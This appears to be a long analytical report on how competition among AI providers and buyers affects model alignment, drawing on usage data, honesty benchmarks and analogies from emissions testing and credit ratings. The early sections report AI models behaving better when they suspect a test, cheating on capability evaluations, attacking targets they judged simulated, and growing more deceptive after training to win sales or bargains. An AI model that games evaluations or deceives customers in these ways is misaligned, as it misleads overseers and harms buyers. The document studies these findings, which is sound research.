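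An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. An older version that suspects a test 20% of the time will misbehave in 8.2% of test runs. A newer one that suspects a test 80% of the time will misbehave in 2.8%. The measured rate has fallen by about two-thirds, but both versions will still misbehave in 10% of runs when a firm deploys them and they recognise that the business is real.

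Awareness of a test can also make a model behave worse, because it thinks nobody will get hurt. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other providers, and recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. This weakens the defence that Opus 5 knew the business in the vending test wasn't real.

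Misconduct can also distort measurements of capability. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model raises its score by cheating and nobody notices, an adopter who buys the highest-scoring model may not be getting the most capable one.

### Has competition made models safer?

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has improved alignment because companies racing to release models have a strong incentive to build better tools for aligning them. His main example is Petri, a system in which one AI model tries to draw out deception, sycophancy or sabotage from another in realistic conversations, and a separate model scores the results. Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said that Petri gave his team "an alignment metric to hill-climb on" for the first time. Rinehart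 reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while capabilities rose, and that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made significant progress but xAI did not.

He connects this with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that nobody knows in advance what will make society safer and that people must find out by trial and correction. Each correction adds to what people know and makes the next one easier. On this view, stopping development because the next step might be dangerous would also stop people from learning how to manage the danger.

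The improvement in scores is good evidence that providers can raise capability and alignment together, but weaker evidence that competition caused the improvement. Competition alone evidently isn't enough, since xAI competes in the same market, and the other companies might have built auditing tools anyway because their staff or governments wanted them. Published audits could still make competition more helpful, because a credible score would let customers see how well aligned a model is.

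That depends on the score continuing to measure what customers care about. A provider that trains and selects models for a better audit score may get models that behave better everywhere, or models that are better at recognising when they are being audited. The results for newer Claude models could reflect some of both.

Total harm can also rise when the failure rate falls. Suppose an older model causes harm in one of every 100 jobs, costing $1,000 each time. A newer one does so in one of every 400, but firms trust it with bank accounts and software systems, so each failure costs $10,000. The expected harm per job rises from $10 to $25. Rinehart himself says there is no guarantee that the trend will continue after the next large jump in capability, and mentions Anthropic's Mythos as a reason for doubt.

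### Training a model to win customers

The tests described so far used models as providers supply them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead studied the effects of training a model to beat its competitors. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories.

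For each product, the model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with a different biography, read both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to produce the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' reasons. They tested each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new products, and had GPT-4o check the pitches for claims that the product description didn't support. They repeated the experiment with candidates and news stories.

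In the headline results, sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, and votes rose by 4.9% while disinformation rose by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. Misconduct increased in nine of the ten comparisons in the main experiment, although the models were instructed to stay truthful.

The gains and the increases in misconduct are on different scales. A 6.3% rise in sales means that the trained model won 56.3% of contests, compared with 50% for an even match. A 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means that the share of deceptive pitches went from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more in every thousand. The headline pairs for sales and elections also combine figures from different training runs. The matched figures are:

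| | Sales contests won | Deceptive pitches | Election contests won | Statements with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen, choices only** | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| **Qwen, choices and reasons** | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| **Llama, choices only** | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| **Llama, choices and reasons** | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |

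In the sales test, Qwen had the largest proportional rise in deception but gained almost no sales, so the deception can hardly have been a side effect of selling better. Llama's 14.0% rise in deception is within the noise. GPT-4o checked Llama's pitches three times and flagged 18, 26 and 26 as deceptive before training, and 28, 26 and 26 afterwards. The election results are more consistent. On social media, Llama won more engagement while its disinformation fell.

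El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. The gains in sales and votes were larger, and deceptive marketing still rose, by 18% on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour became slightly less common. El and Zou conclude that the effects on deceptive marketing and populist language are robust, while the others depend on the audience.

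They also checked one of the sales results with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, so the trained model probably is more persuasive. But neither the people nor the simulated customers received a product. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. A customer who got a plastic one could return it, complain in a review and shop elsewhere next time. The experiment covers only the first sale, when a lie is most likely to benefit the seller. It is more realistic for markets where AI agents do the buying, as El and Zou point out, or for claims that buyers can never check.

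Miceli-Barone and colleagues came closest to a replication by training Qwen3-8B to make as much money as possible from bargaining. Training the seller raised prices by 35–47% of the available gains from trade and lowered its honesty by up to 0.72 points on their five-step scale. In one version, the average buyer paid more than the goods were worth to it. Training the buyer had similar but smaller effects on honesty. Nothing in the reward mentioned deception, and the results held for goods at much higher prices. When the researchers blocked messages between the two sides, the trained buyer lost nearly all of its advantage, which suggests that its messages had been earning it money. This is better evidence than El and Zou's that dishonesty can be profitable, although it also comes from one small model.

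Other experiments suggest less conflict between commercial success and alignment. The KnownLieBench researchers also trained small models to favour the company. This did not significantly increase lying, while training for honesty significantly reduced it. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), where agents bid against one another, telling them that deception was allowed made them deceive more but win no more often. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports that training for "economic alignment" produced agents that outperformed leading commercial models in simulated markets. One of its tests measures whether sellers can keep prices profitable without coordinating, so customers might not welcome some of this success.

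Training small models for commercial success therefore sometimes makes them less honest, though it is unclear how often the dishonesty causes the success. Adopters can do this kind of training themselves, so a firm might buy an honest model and make it less honest. El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election material through OpenAI's service and were blocked by the company's safeguards, but they found no comparable restriction on training a model to make sales.

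## What firms buy and what they say they want

In KnownLieBench, capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever lied to customers, so a firm that chose a model only for its ability would also have got an honest one. But many firms also care about price, and some care about little else. OpenRouter and Vercel, which resell access to AI models, publish records of what their customers use. OpenRouter runs a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway. Both measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for.

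### New versions and old ones

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped, then levelled off within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, while use of GPT-4o and of DeepSeek's model hardly changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but not among the best on benchmarks, and its use grew without visibly reducing use of any other model.

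*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) followed OpenRouter through the rest of the year and added records from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In December 2025 the ten most used models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its tokens, and none had existed in February. The leading model typically kept first place for only a few months.

Customers continued to move to new models in 2026. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took most of the Sonnet family's traffic in its first full month. The older versions stayed available, so customers moved by choice. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that by July, 81% of the gateway's tokens ran on models it had not offered six months earlier.

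In November, the press article *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported that AI models have a "half-life" of six weeks, citing Vercel's data, and that most traffic was on models less than two months old. This probably means that half of all traffic runs on models no more than six weeks old. If use kept halving with every six weeks of age, only about 5% of tokens would run on models older than six months. Vercel's own figure for July was 19%, which would imply a half-life of about 11 weeks. Either turnover sped up a great deal between July and November or the two figures measure different things, so the July figure is safer to rely on.

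New models can also gain share quickly without firms replacing the models in their existing software. Vercel's token volume grew by 59% in July, so additional use made up 37% of that month's tokens, and new models could have gained that share without any firm switching. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, grew largely in this way. By the last week of the month it handled 82% of all Kimi tokens, but use of the older Kimi models had fallen only slightly. The Sonnet upgrade in 2025 looks more like replacement, because Demirer and colleagues found that the fall in use of Claude 3.5 nearly matched the rise in use of Claude 3.7.

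Even when firms do replace an older model with a newer one, this is weak evidence of competitive pressure. Demirer and colleagues found that a new version of a closed model (one whose provider keeps the parameters private) often launches at about its predecessor's price. A firm with no rivals would also want a better model for the same money. Attributing upgrades to competition would require evidence that firms upgrade faster when they have more rivals, or when their rivals have already upgraded.

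Routine upgrading still matters for alignment because a newer model can be less honest than an older one, as Fable 5 was in Andon Labs' tests. A firm that moves to each new version within weeks accepts any loss of honesty without weighing it against performance, because its provider has already made that tradeoff.

### Most tokens go to cheap models

Firms that upgrade quickly are not necessarily buying the most capable model. Demirer and colleagues scored models with an index that combines eight tests, and gave each token on OpenRouter the score of the model that handled it. The median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 between January and December 2025. But even the 90th percentile was only about 0.6, while the best model available scored above 0.7. Customers moved to more capable models as the best models improved, but most of their use stayed well below that level.

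According to *The AI Colander* (2026), by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, a frontier model keeps the lead for about 41 days. Yet in August, among the top models on OpenRouter, about 84% of tokens went to models that were not state of the art. Tunguz calculated that the six models handling most of those tokens delivered about 77% of the frontier's performance at 2.5% of the price of Claude Fable 5.

Much of this cheap use now goes to open-weight models. The figures in the table come from Vercel's August data, reported in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), and from OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026).

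| | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| **Vercel, April 2026** | 11% | under 4% |
| **Vercel, June 2026** | 29% | under 4% |
| **Vercel, July 2026** | 36% | 8.6% |
| **Vercel, August 2026** | 56% | 14% |
| **OpenRouter, late November 2026** | 78% | just over a quarter |

A year earlier, open-weight models had accounted for 31% of tokens on OpenRouter. The November figures imply that a token from a closed model cost, on average, about ten times as much as one from an open-weight model.

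The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports a further drop of 23.2% in August. Vercel calculated that the July price would hardly have changed if customers had kept June's mix of models, so the fall came from customers sending more of their work to cheaper models. About a quarter of the larger teams cut their cost per token by more than 30%, mostly teams that had been paying well above the average. But another quarter paid at least 20% more per token, typically after paying less than the average.

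OpenRouter reports a much larger fall of 84% between early January and late November, but that figure overstates the move to cheap models. Agents reread their earlier work at every step, and providers charge far less for cached text. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one. As agents do more of the work, the average price falls even if nobody changes models.

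Accounts that behave like agents sent 19% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, and OpenRouter attributes the rise of open-weight models largely to these accounts. Firms are therefore using cheap models for work the models do on their own, where misconduct does the most harm.

A cheap model is a sensible choice for many tasks because the best models are hard to tell apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that four companies' best models were within 25 points of one another in March, in a ranking built from people's votes between pairs of answers. Under the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer the first of the four to the last about 54% of the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the best closed one, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and has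 an interest in that conclusion, but the usage records suggest that many buyers agree.

Yet in 2025 buyers seemed to value something that these scores don't capture. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 87% less than closed models with the same score, but had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of the year. They suggest that the scores miss real differences in ability, or that buyers worry about reputation, privacy or customer support. Better conduct could also explain some of the preference for closed models, but nobody has measured how much.

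### When the alignment tax is a price

The fall in prices is a reason to look for the alignment tax in what firms pay for a model, as well as in its performance. The two-firm example assumed that the less aligned model was the more capable one. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which both lied often in KnownLieBench, come from model families at the cheaper end of the market. A firm that picked Claude Opus 4.8 over either of them would lose no performance but would pay more, and that extra expense is part of the alignment tax.

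Suppose a vending operator's agent uses 500 million tokens a month. A cheap model at 20 cents per million tokens costs $100, and an honest one at ten times the price costs $1,000, so the alignment tax is $900 a month. An operator with monthly sales of $200,000 would hardly notice, and might recover the money by not losing a supplier. But a start-up that sells an AI assistant for $5 a month may spend most of its revenue on tokens, and a rival using the cheap model could charge customers much less. Competition on price would then push the start-up towards the less honest model, just as competition on quality pushed the two firms towards the more capable one.

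This tax may shrink. Tunguz estimates that the price of a given level of intelligence falls roughly tenfold a year, in which case the operator's $900 would be $90 a year later. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of GPT-4-class models fell even faster, by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. But firms don't always use falling prices to save money. In 2025 the average price paid on OpenRouter stayed roughly level while the models in use became more capable, so customers used the gain to get better performance.

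Firms may have moved to better models because their rivals did. What counts as adequate can depend on what rivals offer, just as the value of a degree in Hirsch's example depends on how many other people have one. A travel app that took ten seconds to find a flight may have been good enough until another app took two. But the usage records are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that better models became cheap enough to be worth using.

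Demirer and colleagues used open models, which several companies host at different prices, to estimate how strongly buyers react to price. When a host raised its price by 10%, it processed about 10% fewer tokens. Leike had guessed that a 10% performance tax might drive many customers away. Price isn't performance, but this reaction seems mild, since customers could get the identical model elsewhere on the same marketplace. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, so customers didn't make all of these switches themselves. The estimate covers only the short run, and customers may react more over a year.

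### Where buyers pay more

Most of the spending went to expensive models. In July, Anthropic received 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway but handled only 30% of the tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times the combined average of the other providers. Its share was largest in uses where mistakes are expensive. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic received at least 72% of the spending on each of coding agents, back-office agents and application building.

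A model's share of a company's tokens can differ widely from its share of the spending. In an invented example, a vending operator uses a cheap model to sort customers' emails, which takes 90 million tokens a month at 10 cents per million, and an expensive one to negotiate with suppliers, which takes 10 million at $5 per million. The cheap model has 90% of the tokens and 15% of the spending, but the expensive model is the one that could make up a rival bid. Judging how well-behaved the AI in a market is requires knowing what the models are doing, which neither share measures.

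Vercel explains the spending pattern by saying that customers pay more per token when a wrong answer costs them more. The June figures fit this explanation, since back-office agents used 5% of the tokens and accounted for 14% of the spending. But Vercel had explained April's figures the same way, when back-office agents used 15% of the tokens and accounted for only 6% of the spending. Demirer and colleagues' figures also fit the explanation poorly. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings but 16 cents for legal work, where mistakes are presumably more serious. Legal users still adopted new versions quickly, so they wanted the newest model at a low price.

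If Vercel is right about most of its customers, firms will pay for a better model when they bear the cost of a bad one. This is encouraging for errors, such as an agent paying the wrong invoice, because the firm itself loses money. It is much less encouraging for misconduct, such as an agent inventing a bid, because that may save the firm money.

Buyers also can't easily tell from a leaderboard which model is "most capable". In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin found that Sonnet was still more widely used, including in two popular programming tools. He suggests it may have had qualities the benchmark missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with those tools. Sonnet's users may have been buying the most capable model for their own work, but nobody could have predicted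 that from the test scores.

Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI, is a more extreme case and had the fastest launch on Vercel's gateway. In September 2026, it reached more than twice the share of teams on its first day that any other recent model had, according to Vercel's *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history*. Jev returns a decision with a confidence score and can't write text (Constantin, 2026, *The fastest-adopted model on Vercel this year cannot write a word*). Such decisions may be all a firm needs if it has to judge thousands of times a day whether a complaint deserves a refund.

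Fable 5 is a better guide to demand for the most capable general model, which a substantial group of buyers wanted almost as soon as it was released. In the four days after its release in June, it drew 22 requests for every 100 that went to Opus 4.8. US export controls then took it offline until July, when it accounted for 13.2% of the gateway's spending, second only to Opus 4.8. According to Vercel, nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before, but this is weak evidence about loyalty because they had only had a few days to try it.

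The same firm may want the newest, the best and the cheapest model for different jobs. Teams that send Vercel more than 10 million requests a month each use about 35 models regularly. Such a team might use one model to classify requests, another to summarise documents and a frontier model for the hardest step. Smaller firms tend to rely mainly on one model. In the Azure records, which end in June 2025, nearly half of the firms used more than one model in a given month, but most of those still used a single model for over 90% of their work. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mostly experimenting.

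Competitive pressure therefore varies within a firm as well as between firms. A travel company may need the best model for the search that customers compare with a rival's, but have no reason to hurry to replace the model that files its expense claims. If the company keeps a more honest model anywhere, it will probably be where customers can't see the difference in performance.

### Weeks of work for one line of code

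Replacing the model in a working application often takes weeks of extra engineering, although Vercel describes switching models on its gateway as a one-line change. In October 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working application over the past year while keeping the rest of the software. Of those, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, 36% needed more than a month, and 13% found the change almost effortless.

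The new model did at least as well as the old one for 55% of the companies that switched. The other 45% either reworked the application because performance had dropped or went back to the old model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the document-storage company Box, told VentureBeat that executives often assume a newer model will give better results, but that it often doesn't. Engineers write instructions, tools and tests to suit one model's behavior, and the next model behaves differently.

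Companies that fine-tune a model on their own examples lose that work when they switch models. Ren Zhang, who heads AI products at PayPal, said the company decided to do less fine-tuning partly because it would have to repeat the training with each new model. An executive at Upwork, a freelance marketplace, said he would happily switch models partway through a programming exercise but would probably keep the existing one in a live system.

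Vercel and VentureBeat can both be right. Although changing the line of code is easy, it is hard to find out whether the application still works. Vercel's customers have also chosen a service whose main selling point is easy switching, while VentureBeat asked only about applications already in use. A firm building something new has no existing model to replace and can start with the latest one, which is another reason new models gain share so quickly.

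These costs should slow the race between competing firms, although strong enough competition can outweigh them. Suppose a swap occupies two engineers for four weeks and costs $32,000, and each new leading model would earn the firm $10,000 a month more than the one before. With a new leader every 41 days, a firm that skips one release and swaps to the next forgoes about $13,500, which is less than the cost of an extra swap. If the firm has a rival, and each dollar of lead is worth a further $2, as in the two-firm example, skipping a release costs $40,500, so both firms swap every time. Neither gains a lead, and each spends $32,000 on an improvement worth $13,500.

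A firm in that position also has less time to check how a model behaves. If engineers have six weeks between releases and spend four making the software work, they probably won't spend the other two looking for rare cases where the model lies to suppliers. Switching costs also discourage firms from replacing the model they already use, which helps alignment only if that model is well behaved.

VentureBeat didn't ask why companies swapped models or whether the new model was cheaper, but price is a plausible reason. Marshall notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in the week the results appeared and charged a fifth less for it than for the previous version. Switching to a model at a tenth of the market price can save enough to cover weeks of engineering, but only for a company that uses a lot of AI. The operator who would save $900 a month would need about three years to recover the $32,000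 cost of a swap.

### What the usage records miss

The largest gap in all these records is direct sales. Many firms buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, through a cloud company, or as subscriptions for their staff. *State of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, reports that in late 2025 OpenRouter was handling more than 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own service for developers averaged about 8.6 trillion. OpenRouter had grown to 250 trillion a week by the end of November 2026, but it still says it isn't the whole market.

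The buyers missing from the data probably differ from those in it. Demirer and colleagues describe OpenRouter's customers as mostly app developers, and disproportionately young companies. Programming accounted for nearly half of OpenRouter's tokens in their data, and role-play for roughly 15%. A bank with a three-year contract and a compliance department may change models far less often and care less about price. The Azure records cover more established companies, but almost all of their closed-model use was of OpenAI's models, so the records can't show how a bank chooses between OpenAI and Anthropic.

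A single buyer can also skew usage figures. In early December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 77.8 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, about six times as many as the model in second place, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. Its total had fallen by 28% from the week before. A drop that large may reflect changes in use by a few very large users rather than by thousands of firms.

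Even the spending figures are approximate. Vercel values every request at the provider's published price, so discounts for large customers don't appear. Up to July, its open-weight share counted only four laboratories that serve their own models, so it left out open models from other companies. None of these records include firms that run downloaded models on their own machines.

The companies behind the records also have a commercial interest in the subject. Vercel earns money when firms send requests through its gateway, and its report advises them to plan for several models from several providers. OpenRouter charges a fee on what its customers spend. Demirer and colleagues have less of a conflict of interest, but two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third works partly at Amazon, both of which sell access to models. These interests are a reason to be cautious about the claims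 these companies attach to the token counts, such as Vercel's claim that nothing locks a customer in, but they don't make the counts wrong.

The published figures don't connect a firm's choice of model with its rivals' choices, which is the most serious gap for the argument about competition. The Azure data could help, because they record which models each firm uses each day and the firm's industry. Researchers could test whether a firm adopts a new model sooner after others in its industry have, and whether that effect is weaker for firms without close competitors. Baumann and colleagues' survey of European firms is still the closest evidence, although it didn't cover the choice of model.

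### What buyers mean by security

A 2026 Morning Consult survey found that among the largest firms that had changed their AI setup, 49% cited quality as a reason and 48% cited security, privacy or data governance. This could mean that big companies care about safety almost as much as performance.

But most of that second answer concerns the firm's data. Privacy and data governance are about who can see a company's information, where it is kept, and whether a provider may use it to train the next model. A law firm would be negligent not to ask about these before giving a model its clients' contracts, but they have little to do with whether the model tells the truth. Security can also mean that outsiders can't take control of an agent, which is closer to alignment, but because the answer combines security with privacy and data governance, we can't tell how many firms meant this.

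The two concerns can even lead to opposite choices. Suppose a hospital must choose between an honest model that runs only on its provider's servers and a less honest open-weight model. Running the open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would solve its data problem by keeping patient data in the building, but the model would mislead patients as often as it would on any other machine. In a survey, the hospital would correctly count as a buyer that changed its AI for security.

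The percentages also don't show how much performance a firm would give up for either kind of safety. A company may refuse to consider any provider that fails its data rules, and then choose the most capable model among those that pass. To measure the alignment tax that buyers will accept, a survey would have to ask them to choose between, for instance, a model that finishes 90% of jobs and makes something up in 1% of them, and one that finishes 87% and makes something up in 0.1%. It would also have to vary which of the two models the firm's competitors are said to use.

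### Do buyers respond to alignment scores?

Nobody appears to have published data showing that buyers respond to alignment scores. Demirer and colleagues' demand estimates include price, speed and context length, and compare models by ability, but they don't measure honesty or how models behave when unmonitored. If buyers did pay extra for good conduct, the estimates could not separate that from the other unexplained reasons why closed models cost more.

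DeepSeek's growth shows, at most, that any penalty for dishonesty is smaller than the reward for a low price. Its share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 1% in April to about a quarter in July, mainly in consumer-facing work such as personal assistants. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did badly in KnownLieBench, but the growth came largely from V4 Flash, a different model that sold for a sixteenth of the gateway's average price. At that discount, even a customer who valued honesty quite highly might have bought it. Many customers had probably never seen an honesty score for either model.

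Fradkin's method would allow a better test. He compared use of a model before and after a release, and researchers could compare use before and after an alignment result. The result would have to arrive when nothing else was changing. Andon Labs published its vending results for Opus 5 only five days after the model's release, when many customers were trying it for the first time, so any loss of customers put off by the broken agreements would have been hard to detect. A bad score for a model that had been on sale for three months at an unchanged price would be much more informative.

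Buyers would also have to see the score. OpenRouter's page for each model lists its price, speed and data retention policy, so a developer can compare those in a minute. To learn how often a model lies to suppliers, the developer has to find a research paper, check that it covers the right version, and do both again after the next release.

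## When safer options survived competition in other industries

Carmakers have competed to do well in crash tests, while many of their diesels met the nitrogen oxide (NOx) limit in the laboratory and broke it on the road. One possible reason is that buyers can look up a crash rating but can't see how much NOx a car emits. Other possible reasons are that a crash injures the people in the car, while NOx harms everybody who breathes it, and that European regulators enforced the NOx limit badly. Studies of car inspection, car making and credit rating help to separate these explanations, although none could randomly assign firms to more or less competition.

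### Garages that want their customers back

In New York State, drivers must have their cars' emissions tested by licensed private businesses, mostly garages. Strict testing is the safer option because it protects people who live nearby from pollution, but a garage that fails a car may lose the customer, who can get a second test elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) used data from 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010 to study how competition affected strictness.

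The state sets the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can't undercut one another. But a garage that fails a car can lose repair work. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and about 42% of cars normally came back. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee costs more than $2,200 a year, and about half of that is gross profit. Failing one would therefore cost a garage roughly $50 a year in expected profit, assuming that returning customers also had their repairs done there.

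Bennett and colleagues counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each additional competitor was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. The effect is small, but only 7% of cars fail, so it amounts to more than one in every hundred failures. The first competitor probably matters about three times as much as the average one. Bennett and colleagues estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

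Several comparisons suggest that competition for customers made garages more lenient. Facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when they had more test facilities nearby. Competition also had no clear effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. New garages, which need to win customers, responded several times as strongly to nearby competitors as established ones did.

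The most informative comparison is between older and newer cars, which faced different rules. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets self-checks that the car completes only after substantial driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two incomplete self-checks, while newer cars were allowed only one, which made faults much harder to hide this way. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Newer cars also fail less often, so a lenient mechanic has fewer failures to hide, but that alone would hardly reduce the effect to zero. Competition seems to have done little damage where the test was hard to fake.

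Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. Mechanics in crowded areas might also learn tricks from their neighbours. The fixed price is another limitation, because garages that could compete on price might rely less on leniency.

Their estimate of the pollution is weaker than their estimate of the passes. They suggest that the extra passes caused as much pollution as a million additional cars, assuming each wrongly passed car pollutes 20 times as much as an average one. According to the studies they cite, the worst 1% of cars pollute that much, but 7% of cars fail. The worst 5% pollute about ten times as much as average, which would put the estimate below 400,000 cars.

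In 2010 New York State carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109. Competition still weakened the tests on older cars, despite the legal minimum and this enforcement.

Dishonesty under competition doesn't always do much harm. Bennett and colleagues describe earlier research by Jason Snyder on American liver-transplant centres, which competed for organs by exaggerating how ill their patients were. Because competing centres did the same, the livers went to much the same patients as they would have if every centre had been honest. In New York, by contrast, each garage's leniency adds to air pollution, whatever other garages do.

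### Diesels that were clean in the laboratory

Carmakers had more to gain from cheating on emissions than garages did, because they designed the cars. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had cheated on the NOx emissions of 11 million vehicles by using devices that detected a laboratory test and changed how the car ran. Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, already had data that such devices couldn't distort, because it came from roadside sensors that measured European cars as they drove past.

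Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes the researchers' first results, from 288,350 vehicles recorded between 2000 and 2012. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose instead. Misconduct was more common where competition was stronger, but the strictness of the emissions limit mattered more. Tightening the limit by 1% raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%, almost twice the effect of the two measures of competition combined.

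Carmakers still met the limit on expensive cars, whose profit margins could absorb the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers were less likely to mind losing some acceleration. They tended to break it where cleaner exhaust would have cost them a large part of their margin or annoyed buyers who wanted power.

The published version, *The Effect of Tightening Standards on Automakers’ Non‐compliance* (Hu, Chopra and Chen, 2021), covers 148,837 vehicles from 42 carmakers over 15 years. It confirms that carmakers under more pressure from substitutes broke the limit more often, as did those with less advanced cleaning technology. Hu and colleagues measured the effect of stricter limits with a regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden change at the point where a new rule takes effect. This is a fairly strong method for studying the limits, but it provides little evidence about competition,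 because no similar rule suddenly gave some carmakers more rivals. Models with many close substitutes may also have thin margins, which alone could explain the violations.

A car can also exceed the limit on the road without its maker having cheated. The European limit fell from 0.18 grams of NOx per kilometre to 0.08 in 2014. A car that emitted 0.15 grams met the old limit but exceeded the new one, even if its maker had done nothing differently. Some of the measured effect of stricter limits may therefore come from the lower threshold rather than from a change in what manufacturers did.

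Showing buyers the NOx figures might not have helped much. According to *Tightening Vehicle Emissions Standards Resulted in Higher Rates of Automaker Non-Compliance* (Luce, 2021), car buyers put price and safety first, and either put emissions last or find them too hard to judge. Buyers also breathe only a tiny fraction of what their own car emits, so a cleaner car that cost more or accelerated more slowly would appeal mainly to people willing to give something up for other people's health.

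Hu and Chopra recommended better monitoring before stricter limits. They calculated that the European Union's decision after the scandal to double the emissions limit would reduce misconduct by 9–11% in the short term, because more carmakers would find it worthwhile to comply. The air would not necessarily be cleaner, though, because carmakers would be complying with a weaker limit.

### A third rating agency

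Credit rating agencies grade companies and their bonds, from AAA down to D, by how likely the companies are to repay their debts. The company that issues a bond usually pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. The company wants a high grade because it can then borrow more cheaply. A strict rating protects investors, but the agency can lose a customer by giving one.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its growth varied between industries, and Becker and Milbourn used this variation to study how Moody's and S&P responded in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011).

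The older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the estimate was closer to one in nine and less certain. For individual bonds, it was about one in 17.

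The higher grades mattered more because ratings also became worse at separating safe firms from risky ones. They were less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, and they predicted default less well. In one calculation, when Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as suitable for cautious investors. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These ratios depend on few defaults, since only about 1% of the firm-years in the data ended in one.

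Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a strong reason not to risk them by pleasing one client today. If a third agency takes part of those profits, the existing agencies have less to protect. Investors also learn slowly whether a rating was accurate, because many bonds run for ten or twenty years.

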